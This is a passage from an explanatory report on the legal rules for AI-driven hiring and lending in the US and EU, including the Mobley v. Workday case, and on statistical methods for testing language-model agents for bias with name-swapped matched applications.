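On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to eliminate disparate impact theory from civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department accused the EEOC of violating civil rights law. The department reasoned that the EEOC's employment guidelines effectively pressured employers to consider race in hiring and promotion, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*. It also considers the guidelines unconstitutional, as Appel (2026) reported in *DOJ decision calls EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional*. In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices many lenders that are not banks, abandoned disparate impact cases. According to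 Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission reasoned that such cases exceed its authority when nobody alleges intentional discrimination, and that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

The pressure argument has some force. An employer that treats 0.8 as a target and moves applicants up the list by race to reach it commits disparate treatment. But an employer with a low ratio can also justify its practice or replace it for everyone, without choosing anyone by race. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing in 2015, Justice Kennedy, writing for the Court, warned against liability that would drive organisations to adopt quotas, but also wrote that such claims help to expose "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus".

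In October 2026 the EEOC submitted a proposal to rescind the guidelines for White House review. Law360 described the rescission as proposed, so it was not yet final.

The EEOC has stopped collecting data on employers' workforces. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 had reported their workers' sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). In July the commission proposed ending the requirement (Greene, 2026), and on 8 December it voted 2–1 to do so (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*). Andrea Lucas, its chair, argues that companies have misused the data to favour some groups, and that investigators can still subpoena what they need. Kalpana Kotagal, who dissented, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it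 harder to prove."

The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they never directly showed the effects of a screening tool. Ending them doesn't stop an employer from measuring its own hiring process. Lucas told NPR that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its employees' race and gender, and that a decision motivated even partly by such data is unlawful. The insurance company should therefore keep its group data where neither the recruiters who choose candidates nor any AI agent can retrieve it.

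An executive order directs federal agencies, and a Justice Department opinion gives the executive branch's reading of the law, but neither can repeal the provision Congress passed in 1991 or overrule *Griggs*. If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines, an applicant can still bring the same three-step claim, although the parties would have to argue about how large a disparity counts. Employers now have less reason to expect a disparate impact case from the federal government, but private claimants and state agencies can still sue.

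### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private claim of this kind is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to employers, and the disputed features match, rank and suggest applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there.

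Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that the employment statutes did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin rejected that defence at the pleading stage in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, which in law means a person or firm that acts for another, not an AI agent. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated one of their traditional functions to Workday by having it reject applicants or advance them to the next stage.

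Lin distinguished this from ordinary software. If an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also posed a hypothetical to Workday in which a vendor secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't have intended it, and unless the vendor was liable, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But she rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers.

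Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew of its tools' effects, but under appeals court precedent, knowing that a policy has adverse effects is not enough to prove intent. This complicates the use of name-swap tests as evidence. A lower score for "Tariq" than for "Thomas" suggests disparate treatment, yet the company may never have intended it, and it is unsettled whose intent counts when a model does this. Disparate impact claims don't require proof of intent, so the federal retreat from them arguably matters more for AI than for human recruiters.

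The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued on 16 May, let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, a group suit that people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over since September 2020. At this early stage Mobley needed only substantial allegations of a shared policy. Lin found one in the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants, but she did not find that the software discriminates. When Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she answered that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to leave people uninformed.

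In 2026 the parties disputed which laws apply and who has to produce evidence. On 6 March Lin ruled that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An applicant can therefore use the same age statistics to support a disparate impact claim in one part of the country but not in another.

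On 29 May Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and the tests served to provide legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler also held that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it had submitted to the EEOC, a kind of report the commission has now voted to end.

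Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing. But the ruling relied on Workday's statement that the tests had no business purpose, so a company that gives its results to engineers to fix the workflow may weaken its claim to keep them secret. If it does keep them secret, it can't easily use them to defend itself.

In a further ruling on 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination statute because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under that statute, Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. The plaintiff alleges that the tools can detect medical leave and patterns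 of treatment and recovery, and a rule about career gaps might do something similar. Lin struck out two late additions, an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory based on Workday's own hiring.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to add nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says that the data in the case do not include age, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or offer an opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions on 9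 March 2027.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence because people who join such a suit have mostly been rejected, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software discriminates. It would be more useful to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with the feature to the same rates at employers without it. Much of the dispute therefore arises from missing records. The insurance company can avoid this problem by recording which agents ran for each applicant, which versions they used, what score they gave and what the recruiter saw, and by storing the applicant's age band separately.

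### Duties in the states, in lending and in the EU

Most US rules still do not require a bias test, but they do require records or explanations that make one possible.

| Rules | What to test | What to record | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII and the Uniform Guidelines | No general duty, but validation where there is adverse impact | Applications for at least a year, and results by sex and race | Records to the EEOC when it investigates |
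| California's employment regulations | No direct duty, but testing counts as evidence | Data from automated decisions for four years | Nothing specific to automated systems |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed | A yearly impact assessment | Assessments for three years after the system's last use | Notice to applicants, reasons for a refusal, and discovered discrimination to the attorney general |
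| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No general duty | Most loan applications for 25 months | The main reasons for refusing credit |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | Data, for likely bias | Technical documentation, and logs for at least six months | Notice to the people affected, and an explanation on request |

California regulations that took effect in October 2025 allow a court or agency to consider whether an employer tested its system, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that keeps its tests privileged gives up some of the benefit of having them considered. From January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must also notify people before using automated technology for decisions such as hiring.

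HR Dive reported in March that Colorado's act was due to take effect at the end of June 2026 and would require employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. Lawmakers had already postponed it once, so an employer there should confirm which text and start date now apply.

Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. That provision doesn't itself require a test. New Jersey adopted regulations in December 2025 that write disparate impact into its civil rights rules and apply it to automated hiring tools. These regulations don't depend on federal enforcement, so New Jersey employers have the same reason as before to look for less discriminatory alternatives.

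The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against loan applicants. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from the regulation that implements the act, so federal enforcement will probably concentrate on disparate treatment. The regulation also gives lenders a privilege to keep the results of a "self-test" confidential if they correct any likely violation they find. A self-test has to create new evidence, for example by sending in matched test applicants, so an analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify. This privilege creates a better incentive than the one in *Mobley*, because lenders have to act on their results to keep it.

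EU law already prohibits indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact, unless the organisation can justify the practice as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing personal credit and triaging emergency patients. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

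Under the act, a provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. It must examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and correct them. An insurer that assembles its own workflow from a purchased model could be a provider, and would then have to examine its test data even if it trains nothing. Systems that keep learning after launch need safeguards against biased outputs becoming later inputs. The enquiry agent's notes pose a similar risk. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

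Testing for ethnic bias requires data about ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, along with data about health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, restrict access to the data, not share it with other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An employer can compare applicants by sex or age under ordinary data protection rules, because neither is on the sensitive list. It needs the AI Act exception or another legal basis to compare ethnic groups or check how disabled applicants fare.

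## Building test cases that differ only in the applicant's group

An employer with no data on its applicants' ethnicity can still test its workflow for ethnic bias by writing the applications itself. It submits one application under several names and checks whether the result changes. The copies form a matched set, meaning they differ only in a signal of group membership, here the name. If one name consistently does worse than another, the name is therefore the likely cause.

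In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered real job adverts with fictitious résumés and counted the callbacks. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports that résumés with distinctively White-sounding names received substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with distinctively Black-sounding names. Researchers call this design a correspondence audit. In a test of an agentic workflow, the software takes the employer's place, so a company can repeat the experiment whenever it changes a model or a prompt.

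### From one application to a matched set

The insurance company begins with a realistic application that doesn't indicate the applicant's group, leaving out the name, photo, age, nationality, religion and any mention of health. It should write some weak applications as well as strong ones. Yashwant and colleagues include candidates who clearly don't fit the job, because a biased system can also promote unqualified people from a favoured group, and a test with only strong candidates would miss this.

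The company then checks how difficult each case is. An outstanding applicant will probably be accepted, and a hopeless one rejected, under any name, so borderline cases reveal the most about bias. A recruiter can rate each application without knowing the writer's intended rating. For AgentFairBench, which tests hiring, lending and triage decisions, Morla and colleagues asked one practitioner in each field to rate every profile. The practitioners agreed with 40 of the 48 intended difficulty labels.

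Next, the company makes the versions. Two are enough to compare women with men, but Morla and colleagues make six, one for each combination of three racial groups and two sexes, so that they can detect a penalty that affects only Black women. The company has to change the name everywhere it appears, including in email addresses, because a leftover "thomas.baker" would spoil the comparison.

The company submits each version separately, so that the model can't detect the comparison and even out its answers. In this workflow, the company must also test each version against the same 399 competitors. It has to restore the enquiry agent's notes to the same starting point before every run, so that the agent doesn't handle the second version with notes from the first. It then compares the decisions and the scores.

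### Decisions that flip and scores that move

Two measures are standard. One is the counterfactual flip rate, the share of matched pairs in which the decision differs. The other covers the scores:

mean absolute score difference = sum of the score differences, ignoring plus and minus signs ÷ all pairs

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) averages both measures over every pair of versions when a set has more than two.

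Suppose the insurance company submits ten applications, each once as Thomas Baker and once as Tariq Hussain. An application needs 50 points to continue.

| Application | Score as Thomas | Score as Tariq | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 76 | −5 | Both continue |
| 2 | 74 | 70 | −4 | Both continue |
| 3 | 68 | 63 | −5 | Both continue |
| 4 | 66 | 67 | +1 | Both continue |
| 5 | 61 | 57 | −4 | Both continue |
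| 6 | 58 | 54 | −4 | Both continue |
| 7 | 53 | 48 | −5 | Only Thomas continues |
| 8 | 49 | 51 | +2 | Only Tariq continues |
| 9 | 44 | 40 | −4 | Both rejected |
| 10 | 35 | 33 | −2 | Both rejected |

Two of the ten decisions change, so the flip rate is 20%. Ignoring signs, the differences add up to 36, so the mean absolute score difference is 3.6 points.

Neither figure shows which name does worse. The two flips go in opposite directions, so seven applications continue under each name and the impact ratio is 1.0. But Tariq scores lower in eight of the ten pairs, and the mean signed difference is 3.0 points against Tariq. Most of this gap comes from applications that get the same decision under both names. Tariq could still lose a place later, because the ranking agent sorts by score. If the pass mark were 60 instead of 50, the only flip would be application 5, and it would go against Tariq.

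The company should therefore report flips in each direction and the average difference with its sign, alongside the two standard measures. It also needs to submit identical inputs more than once (replicates), because some decisions would flip even if the name stayed the same.

### How the test signals the group

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which sells software to contact centres. They tested how 18 language models, from small ones up to GPT-5, grade call handlers, a task that can affect the handlers' pay and promotion. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the calls, such as whether the handler had greeted the customer. The test used 3,000 real transcripts and 30 questions, and it covered a single grading step rather than a chain of agents.

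When the researchers changed only the handler's name to signal a different ethnicity, an average of 6.0% of answers flipped across the models. When they also added small linguistic cues, such as a "Gracias" from a Hispanic handler, the figure rose to 9.7%. For religion, it rose from 6.3% with a name alone to 9.2% with phrases such as "Inshallah" or "God bless". A company that tests only names could therefore underestimate how differently its workflow treats people who reveal their background in other ways.

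Adding words to a transcript might change what the handler communicated. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet compare each altered transcript with the original, and it rejected 20% of the ethnicity and religion versions because their meaning had changed. People then checked the versions with linguistic cues and judged that 98% kept the original meaning. These checks make the comparison more credible, but Claude 4 Sonnet was also one of the 18 models under test, and it had the lowest flip rate. Its rate may have been low partly because it had already removed the pairs it considered different.

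The average share of answers that flipped in the study ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, but these averages cover 13 kinds of change, many of them unrelated to protected groups. The largest effect came from showing the model earlier coaching notes about the same handler, which flipped 16.4% of answers. The averages also include flips that would have happened without any change. On unchanged transcripts, Claude 4 Sonnet flipped 1.3% of its answers and DeepSeek R1 flipped 9.0%, not far below DeepSeek R1's average of 10.9% on altered transcripts.

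Accuracy was a poor predictor of flip rate. GPT-4o mini answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a flip rate of 10.9%, while GPT-5 mini on a low-effort setting answered 81% correctly and had a flip rate of 6.3%.

### Which way the decisions flip

In medical triage, whether a swap makes a patient's rating more or less urgent matters more than how many ratings change. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 matched pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department. They kept each patient's real complaint, vital signs and medication, and added an invented first name. They then made a second version with the opposite sex and a new name from the same racial group, so that the swap would not also change race. Five models rated every version on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

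In a separate condition, the researchers deleted the name, age and sex from every case. They treat this as a possible remedy, but it also helps show how much results vary by chance, because the two versions of a pair should then be identical.

| Model | Pairs rated differently after the swap | Less urgent ratings for the woman, per one for the man | Pairs rated differently with name, age and sex deleted |
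|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because every flip rate in the first column exceeds the 5% threshold they set in advance. The last column makes that conclusion doubtful for three of the models. Nemotron's answers changed more often between versions that should have been the same, so its 43.8% mostly shows that it is too unstable for this task. Mistral's flips also look like ordinary variation.

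DeepSeek is the most instructive case because an auditor who looked only at its flip rate would have missed its gender bias. With the patient's details present, the woman received the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. When the researchers deleted those details, the ratio was exactly 1.00, but the flip rate barely changed. In chest pain cases, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man.

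A calibration check would also have missed it, because among patients who got the same rating from DeepSeek, the hospital's admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Averages over all women hid differences between age groups. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those over 64. The best-documented gap in human care for heart attacks affects younger women, so a hospital that tested only where doctors are known to go wrong could have missed Gemini's gap among older women.

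These results are based on written summaries, whereas a triage nurse also sees how a patient looks, breathes and walks. The models are mostly small and no longer current, and the study did not examine whether any patient came to harm. It does show that, for each complaint, a hospital should count the flips in each direction.

### From scores to places on a shortlist

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, applied the method to ranking. Their August 2026 test used five jobs and 100 synthetic candidates. A language model extracted each candidate's skills and experience, and a second, smaller model ranked the candidates by how closely this text matched the job description. The researchers intended the test as a worked example, not an audit of a deployed product.

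Each candidate appeared in a baseline version and nine others. The baseline was a young man with a French name who lived nearby, spoke only French and had no disability. The other versions changed the sex, age, name origin, commuting distance, languages or disability status. The researchers computed nine measures for each of the ten versions. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Three of those four, including the baseline's result, concerned the general quality of the ranking, so only one was a possible sign of bias.

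The average score rose by only 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet candidates moved an average of four to five places in a list of 100. When many candidates have nearly equal scores, a very small change is enough to reorder them.

The test passed any flip rate of up to 5%, and the highest was 3.2%. The 5% limit is looser than it sounds, because only ten candidates in each list of 100 made the shortlist. Even if all ten lost their places to others, the flip rate would be 20%. At a rate of 3.2%, 8 of the 50 shortlisted candidates, or 16%, lost their places. The insurance company also shortlists one applicant in ten, so it should report the share of shortlisted applicants who drop out when the signal changes.

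One limit of the design is that most versions changed several signals at once. For example, one version replaced the young man with an older woman who lived far away and also spoke English, so it is impossible to tell which change affected her result.

The researchers also ranked each version only against other candidates with the same signals. If the system had deducted 0.05 from everyone with a disability, all 100 candidates in that list would have lost 0.05 and kept their places, so the shortlist measures could not have revealed the penalty. The researchers would have seen it when they compared raw scores, and they found none. The insurance company should change one applicant at a time and keep the competitors the same.

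Finally, a language model rewrote the résumés to add the signals, and it could have accidentally altered the qualifications. The proposed check compares a candidate's score before and after the rewriting, but the test uses the same comparison to detect bias. Having a recruiter compare the two texts would be a better safeguard.

### The limits of names

A name suggests more than race and sex. When Morla and colleagues checked how people perceived the names in their test, the intended race was almost always clear, but perceived social class was closely correlated with it. Names also differ in how familiar they are. If Tariq scores lower than Thomas, the model may be reacting to race, to assumed poverty or to a rarer name. Morla and colleagues accept that no test based on names can fully separate these.

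The company can narrow the possibilities by using several names for each group and asking people beforehand what each name suggests. It can then compare names that suggest the same class. It should also swap names within a group, as Young and Matthews did when they replaced "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". These swaps changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings, with almost no tendency in either direction. When only the words for the patient's sex were changed, the woman received the less urgent rating 1.57 times as often as the man, so the bias did not depend on the name alone.

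Gemini's results from the same experiment are harder to trust. A new name from the same group changed 18.5% of its ratings, more than the 11.7% for a new name and sex together. Young and Matthews suggest that the ratings are more stable when name and sex match. But they ran these extra tests on a different hosting service from the main test, and all three changed between 18.0% and 19.2% of ratings, so the change of service may be responsible. Every version in a comparison should run on the same service.

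Age and disability need a different approach, because no name reliably signals them. Morla and colleagues left age out of their benchmark for this reason. The insurance company could use graduation dates to signal age, but an applicant who graduated in 1988 and lists only six years of work would have an unexplained gap of decades. The company could fill that gap with an earlier career in an unrelated field, and have recruiters confirm that the two versions are equally qualified.

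For disability, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues added a neutral statement, such as that the handler uses a screen reader. Adding any sentence might change the score, so the company also needs a control version with an equally long, irrelevant sentence, such as one about using a second monitor.

Changing an applicant's name can contradict other clues to their group in the application. If the company replaces "Emma" with "James" but leaves in her women's college, it has tested how the workflow treats an unusual application. It should first look for schools, societies, career gaps and phrasing that reveal a group. It can then run one set of tests in which only the name changes and another in which the surrounding clues change with it, and report the results separately. Changing one clue at a time will show which ones affect the score.

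Synthetic applications may also be too tidy. Real CVs have odd formatting, irrelevant jobs and missing dates, and a model may respond to them differently. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. The company can avoid much of this by starting from its own past applications, with identifying details removed. If a language model writes any of the versions, somebody should check a sample for stereotypes it added.

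Even a careful swap falls short of the causal counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues define, and Morla and colleagues say plainly that their own test does not meet that standard. The company should therefore report "the effect of the name" and not "the effect of being a woman". It can go a little further by crossing the name with a likely consequence of sex, such as a career gap. This takes four versions:

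| | No career gap | Two-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Emma | 70 | 60 |
| James | 70 | 60 |

With these invented scores, changing the name has no effect, but a gap costs ten points under either name.

### Rules that apply to everyone

A matched set that changes only the name would detect no bias in this workflow, which treats Emma and James identically. The four versions also show how much a career gap lowers an applicant's score, but not how many women and men in the real pool have one, so they can't show whether the deduction removes more women than men.

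The enquiry step, which closed far more women's files than men's, poses the same problem. A test applicant answers the agent's email on whatever day the tester chooses, so Emma and James will either both meet the seven-day deadline or both miss it. If real women more often reply on the ninth day, perhaps because they are looking after children, swapping the names will not reveal the disparity. The company can find it only in the records of real applicants.

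## Telling a real disparity from random variation

The records of real applicants show a gap at the enquiry step, but chance also affects the counts. If the insurance company ran the same workflow on 400 new applicants, the counts would change. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the records.

### Comparing two selection rates

Suppose 240 of 400 applicants from group A advance, and 69 of 150 from group B. The rates are 60% and 46%, and the impact ratio is 0.77. The two-proportion z-test divides the gap by the typical size of a chance gap:

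z = (a − b) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)]

Here a and b are the two selection rates, m and n are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate (309 of 550, or 56%). The gap is 0.14 and the typical chance gap is 0.0475, so z is about 2.9. If both groups had the same chance of advancing, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in a thousand, a probability called the p-value. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below -1.96.

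Now suppose 24 of 40 advance from group A and 7 of 15 from group B. The impact ratio is almost the same, 0.78, but z is only about 0.9. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

A gap is practically significant if it is large enough to matter. If 24,000 of 40,000 people in one group advance and 23,600 of 40,000 in another do, z is again 2.9, but the impact ratio is 0.98. In their study of older screening software, Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

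A non-significant result from a small test is not evidence of fairness. With 40 and 15 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from 43 percentage points against group B to 16 points in its favour. A vendor that reports "no significant difference" from such a test has not ruled out a large disparity, so the insurance company should ask for the interval as well as the p-value.

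The company's own shortlist of 17 women and 23 men has a z-score of 1.0. The enquiry step has a z-score of 4.6, and a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in a million.

### Replicates and the noise floor

Language models add a second source of random variation, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Testers measure this variation with replicates, which are repeated runs of the same input. The noise floor is the spread in results expected from this variation alone, when group membership has no effect.

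In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor of a clinical agent that makes five model calls in a fixed order, from triage to documentation. They ran each of 16 invented patients through it ten times without changing anything. With a model that the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted it. The insurance company therefore has to measure its own noise floor for each decision.

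The counterfactual flip rate is a blunt tool for finding bias above this floor. Suppose the workflow advances an application with probability p under one name and q under another. With one run each, the decisions differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which rearranges to

expected flip rate = average of 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the average noise floor for the two names. If one name has a 60% chance of advancing and the other 50%, the average floor is 49% and the expected flip rate is 50%. A ten-point disadvantage adds just one point to the flip rate, so a flip rate close to the noise floor doesn't rule out bias.

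The direction of the flips is more informative. McNemar's test ignores the pairs with the same decision and checks whether the rest split evenly between the two directions. Chance alone would almost never produce a split like DeepSeek's 91 to 10 against women with chest pain in the Boston triage study. The test needs only one run per version, but it can miss a bias that hurts women in some cases and helps them in others. The company also needs repeated runs to tell whether the name affected one particular application.

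Testers can reduce the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave exactly the same results each time, but a hosted model still changed its decision in 2.3% of comparisons. Testers can also take the majority decision of five runs, which cut Haiku's noise floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. But if the company then deploys single runs, it has tested a different system from the one it uses. Testers can also start both versions from the same random seed, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) did for every comparison.

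### Separating the name from the wording

A model can always give the same answer to the same input and still react to any edit. In the contact-centre study by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its answer on an unchanged transcript but changed 10.6% of its answers on altered ones. The researchers treat such a gap as a sign of unfairness.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that a model is biased just because its answers change when a patient's sex is swapped. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. They also reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice from two Llama models. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the advice changed more than it did across repeated runs of the same text, but in 12 of those 14, it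 did not change significantly more than it did after a paraphrase.

The insurance company should therefore add a harmlessly reworded control version of each application. The rewording should change about as many words as the group signal does, because Yang and colleagues found that heavier paraphrasing generally flips more answers.

This control can miss a bias if the company compares only the amount of change. A paraphrase may move scores up or down at random, while a woman's name always lowers them. Yang and colleagues found a consistent shift like this when they asked Qwen3-32B whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the biography to a woman's flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, but it lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit on average, which would reduce a 50% probability to about 38%.

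### Why six groups look further apart than two runs

AgentFairBench compares six versions of each application. Its developers first compared the range of the six scores (the highest minus the lowest) with the difference between two runs of the same input. They later found that this was a mistake, because the range of six scores tends to be larger than the difference between two even if the names have no effect.

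To see why, suppose a model's scores for one application vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. Any value x lies inside the range of k scores unless all k scores are below it or all k are above it. If F(x) is the probability that a single score falls below x, then

average range = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

For normally distributed noise, the expected range is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six. The average six-group range is therefore about 2.25 times the average difference between two runs, even when there is no group effect. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial disparity.

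Decisions have the same problem. If a model accepts an application at random in 10% of runs, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs are not unanimous 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

To correct for this, the tester uses each application's replicates to simulate six scores that differ only by noise, then compares the observed range with the simulated range. If the names have no effect, the average observed range divided by the average simulated range should be close to 1. The simulation uses a separate noise level for each application, because pooling applications with steady scores and those with erratic scores would make the noise floor too high.

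Morla and colleagues also use a within-set randomisation test, which looks for a consistent ordering of the groups. Across the ten applications submitted as both Thomas Baker and Tariq Hussain, Tariq's average score was 3.0 points lower. If the name has no effect, each score in a pair was equally likely to go with either name. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to keep or swap the names within the ten pairs. Only 12 of them give a gap of at least 3.0 points in either direction, so the p-value is 0.012.

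With six names there are too many arrangements to list, so a computer shuffles the labels within each application 10,000 times. Each time, it records the gap between the highest and lowest group averages. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed gap.

The test cannot use the range of scores within each application, because swapping the names does not change it. If Thomas scored 81 and Tariq 76, the range is 5 before and after the swap. All 1,024 arrangements have the same average range, 3.6 points, so the p-value would be 1 however biased the model was.

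### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage from Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They tested five conditions: deciding directly, following a longer instruction that didn't ask for reasoning, reasoning step by step, simulating a discussion between two reviewers, and having the option to request more information. Haiku and Llama ran every condition in every domain, while the reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover two conditions in hiring. That makes 34 combinations of model, condition and domain, or cells.

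Each condition was a single model call. The "panel" was one model writing both parts, and no tool ran when a model requested information. The benchmark therefore tests decisions under agent-like instructions, not a workflow in which agents pass work to each other.

Six cells stood out on one of the two measures. The p-values below include a correction for the number of tests.

| Model, domain and condition | Range ÷ noise range | Randomisation p-value |
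|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, step-by-step reasoning | 1.89 | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending, may request information | 2.40 | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring, direct | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, simulated panel | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, simulated panel | 0.90 | 0.042 |

In the first two cells, the scores varied more than noise would explain, but no group consistently scored higher or lower than the others. Llama gave almost identical answers on repeated runs, so its noise floor is tiny and the ratio is unreliable. Morla and colleagues advise cautious readers to discount both cells.

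The other four cells had ordinary spreads but a consistent ordering, with White-male-coded names scoring lowest in all four. The standard deviation of the group effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the run-to-run noise, and the highest and lowest group averages were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. In the Sonnet cell with direct decisions, 50.0% of applications with White-male-coded names advanced, compared with 64.6% of those with Black-female-coded names, an impact ratio of 0.77.

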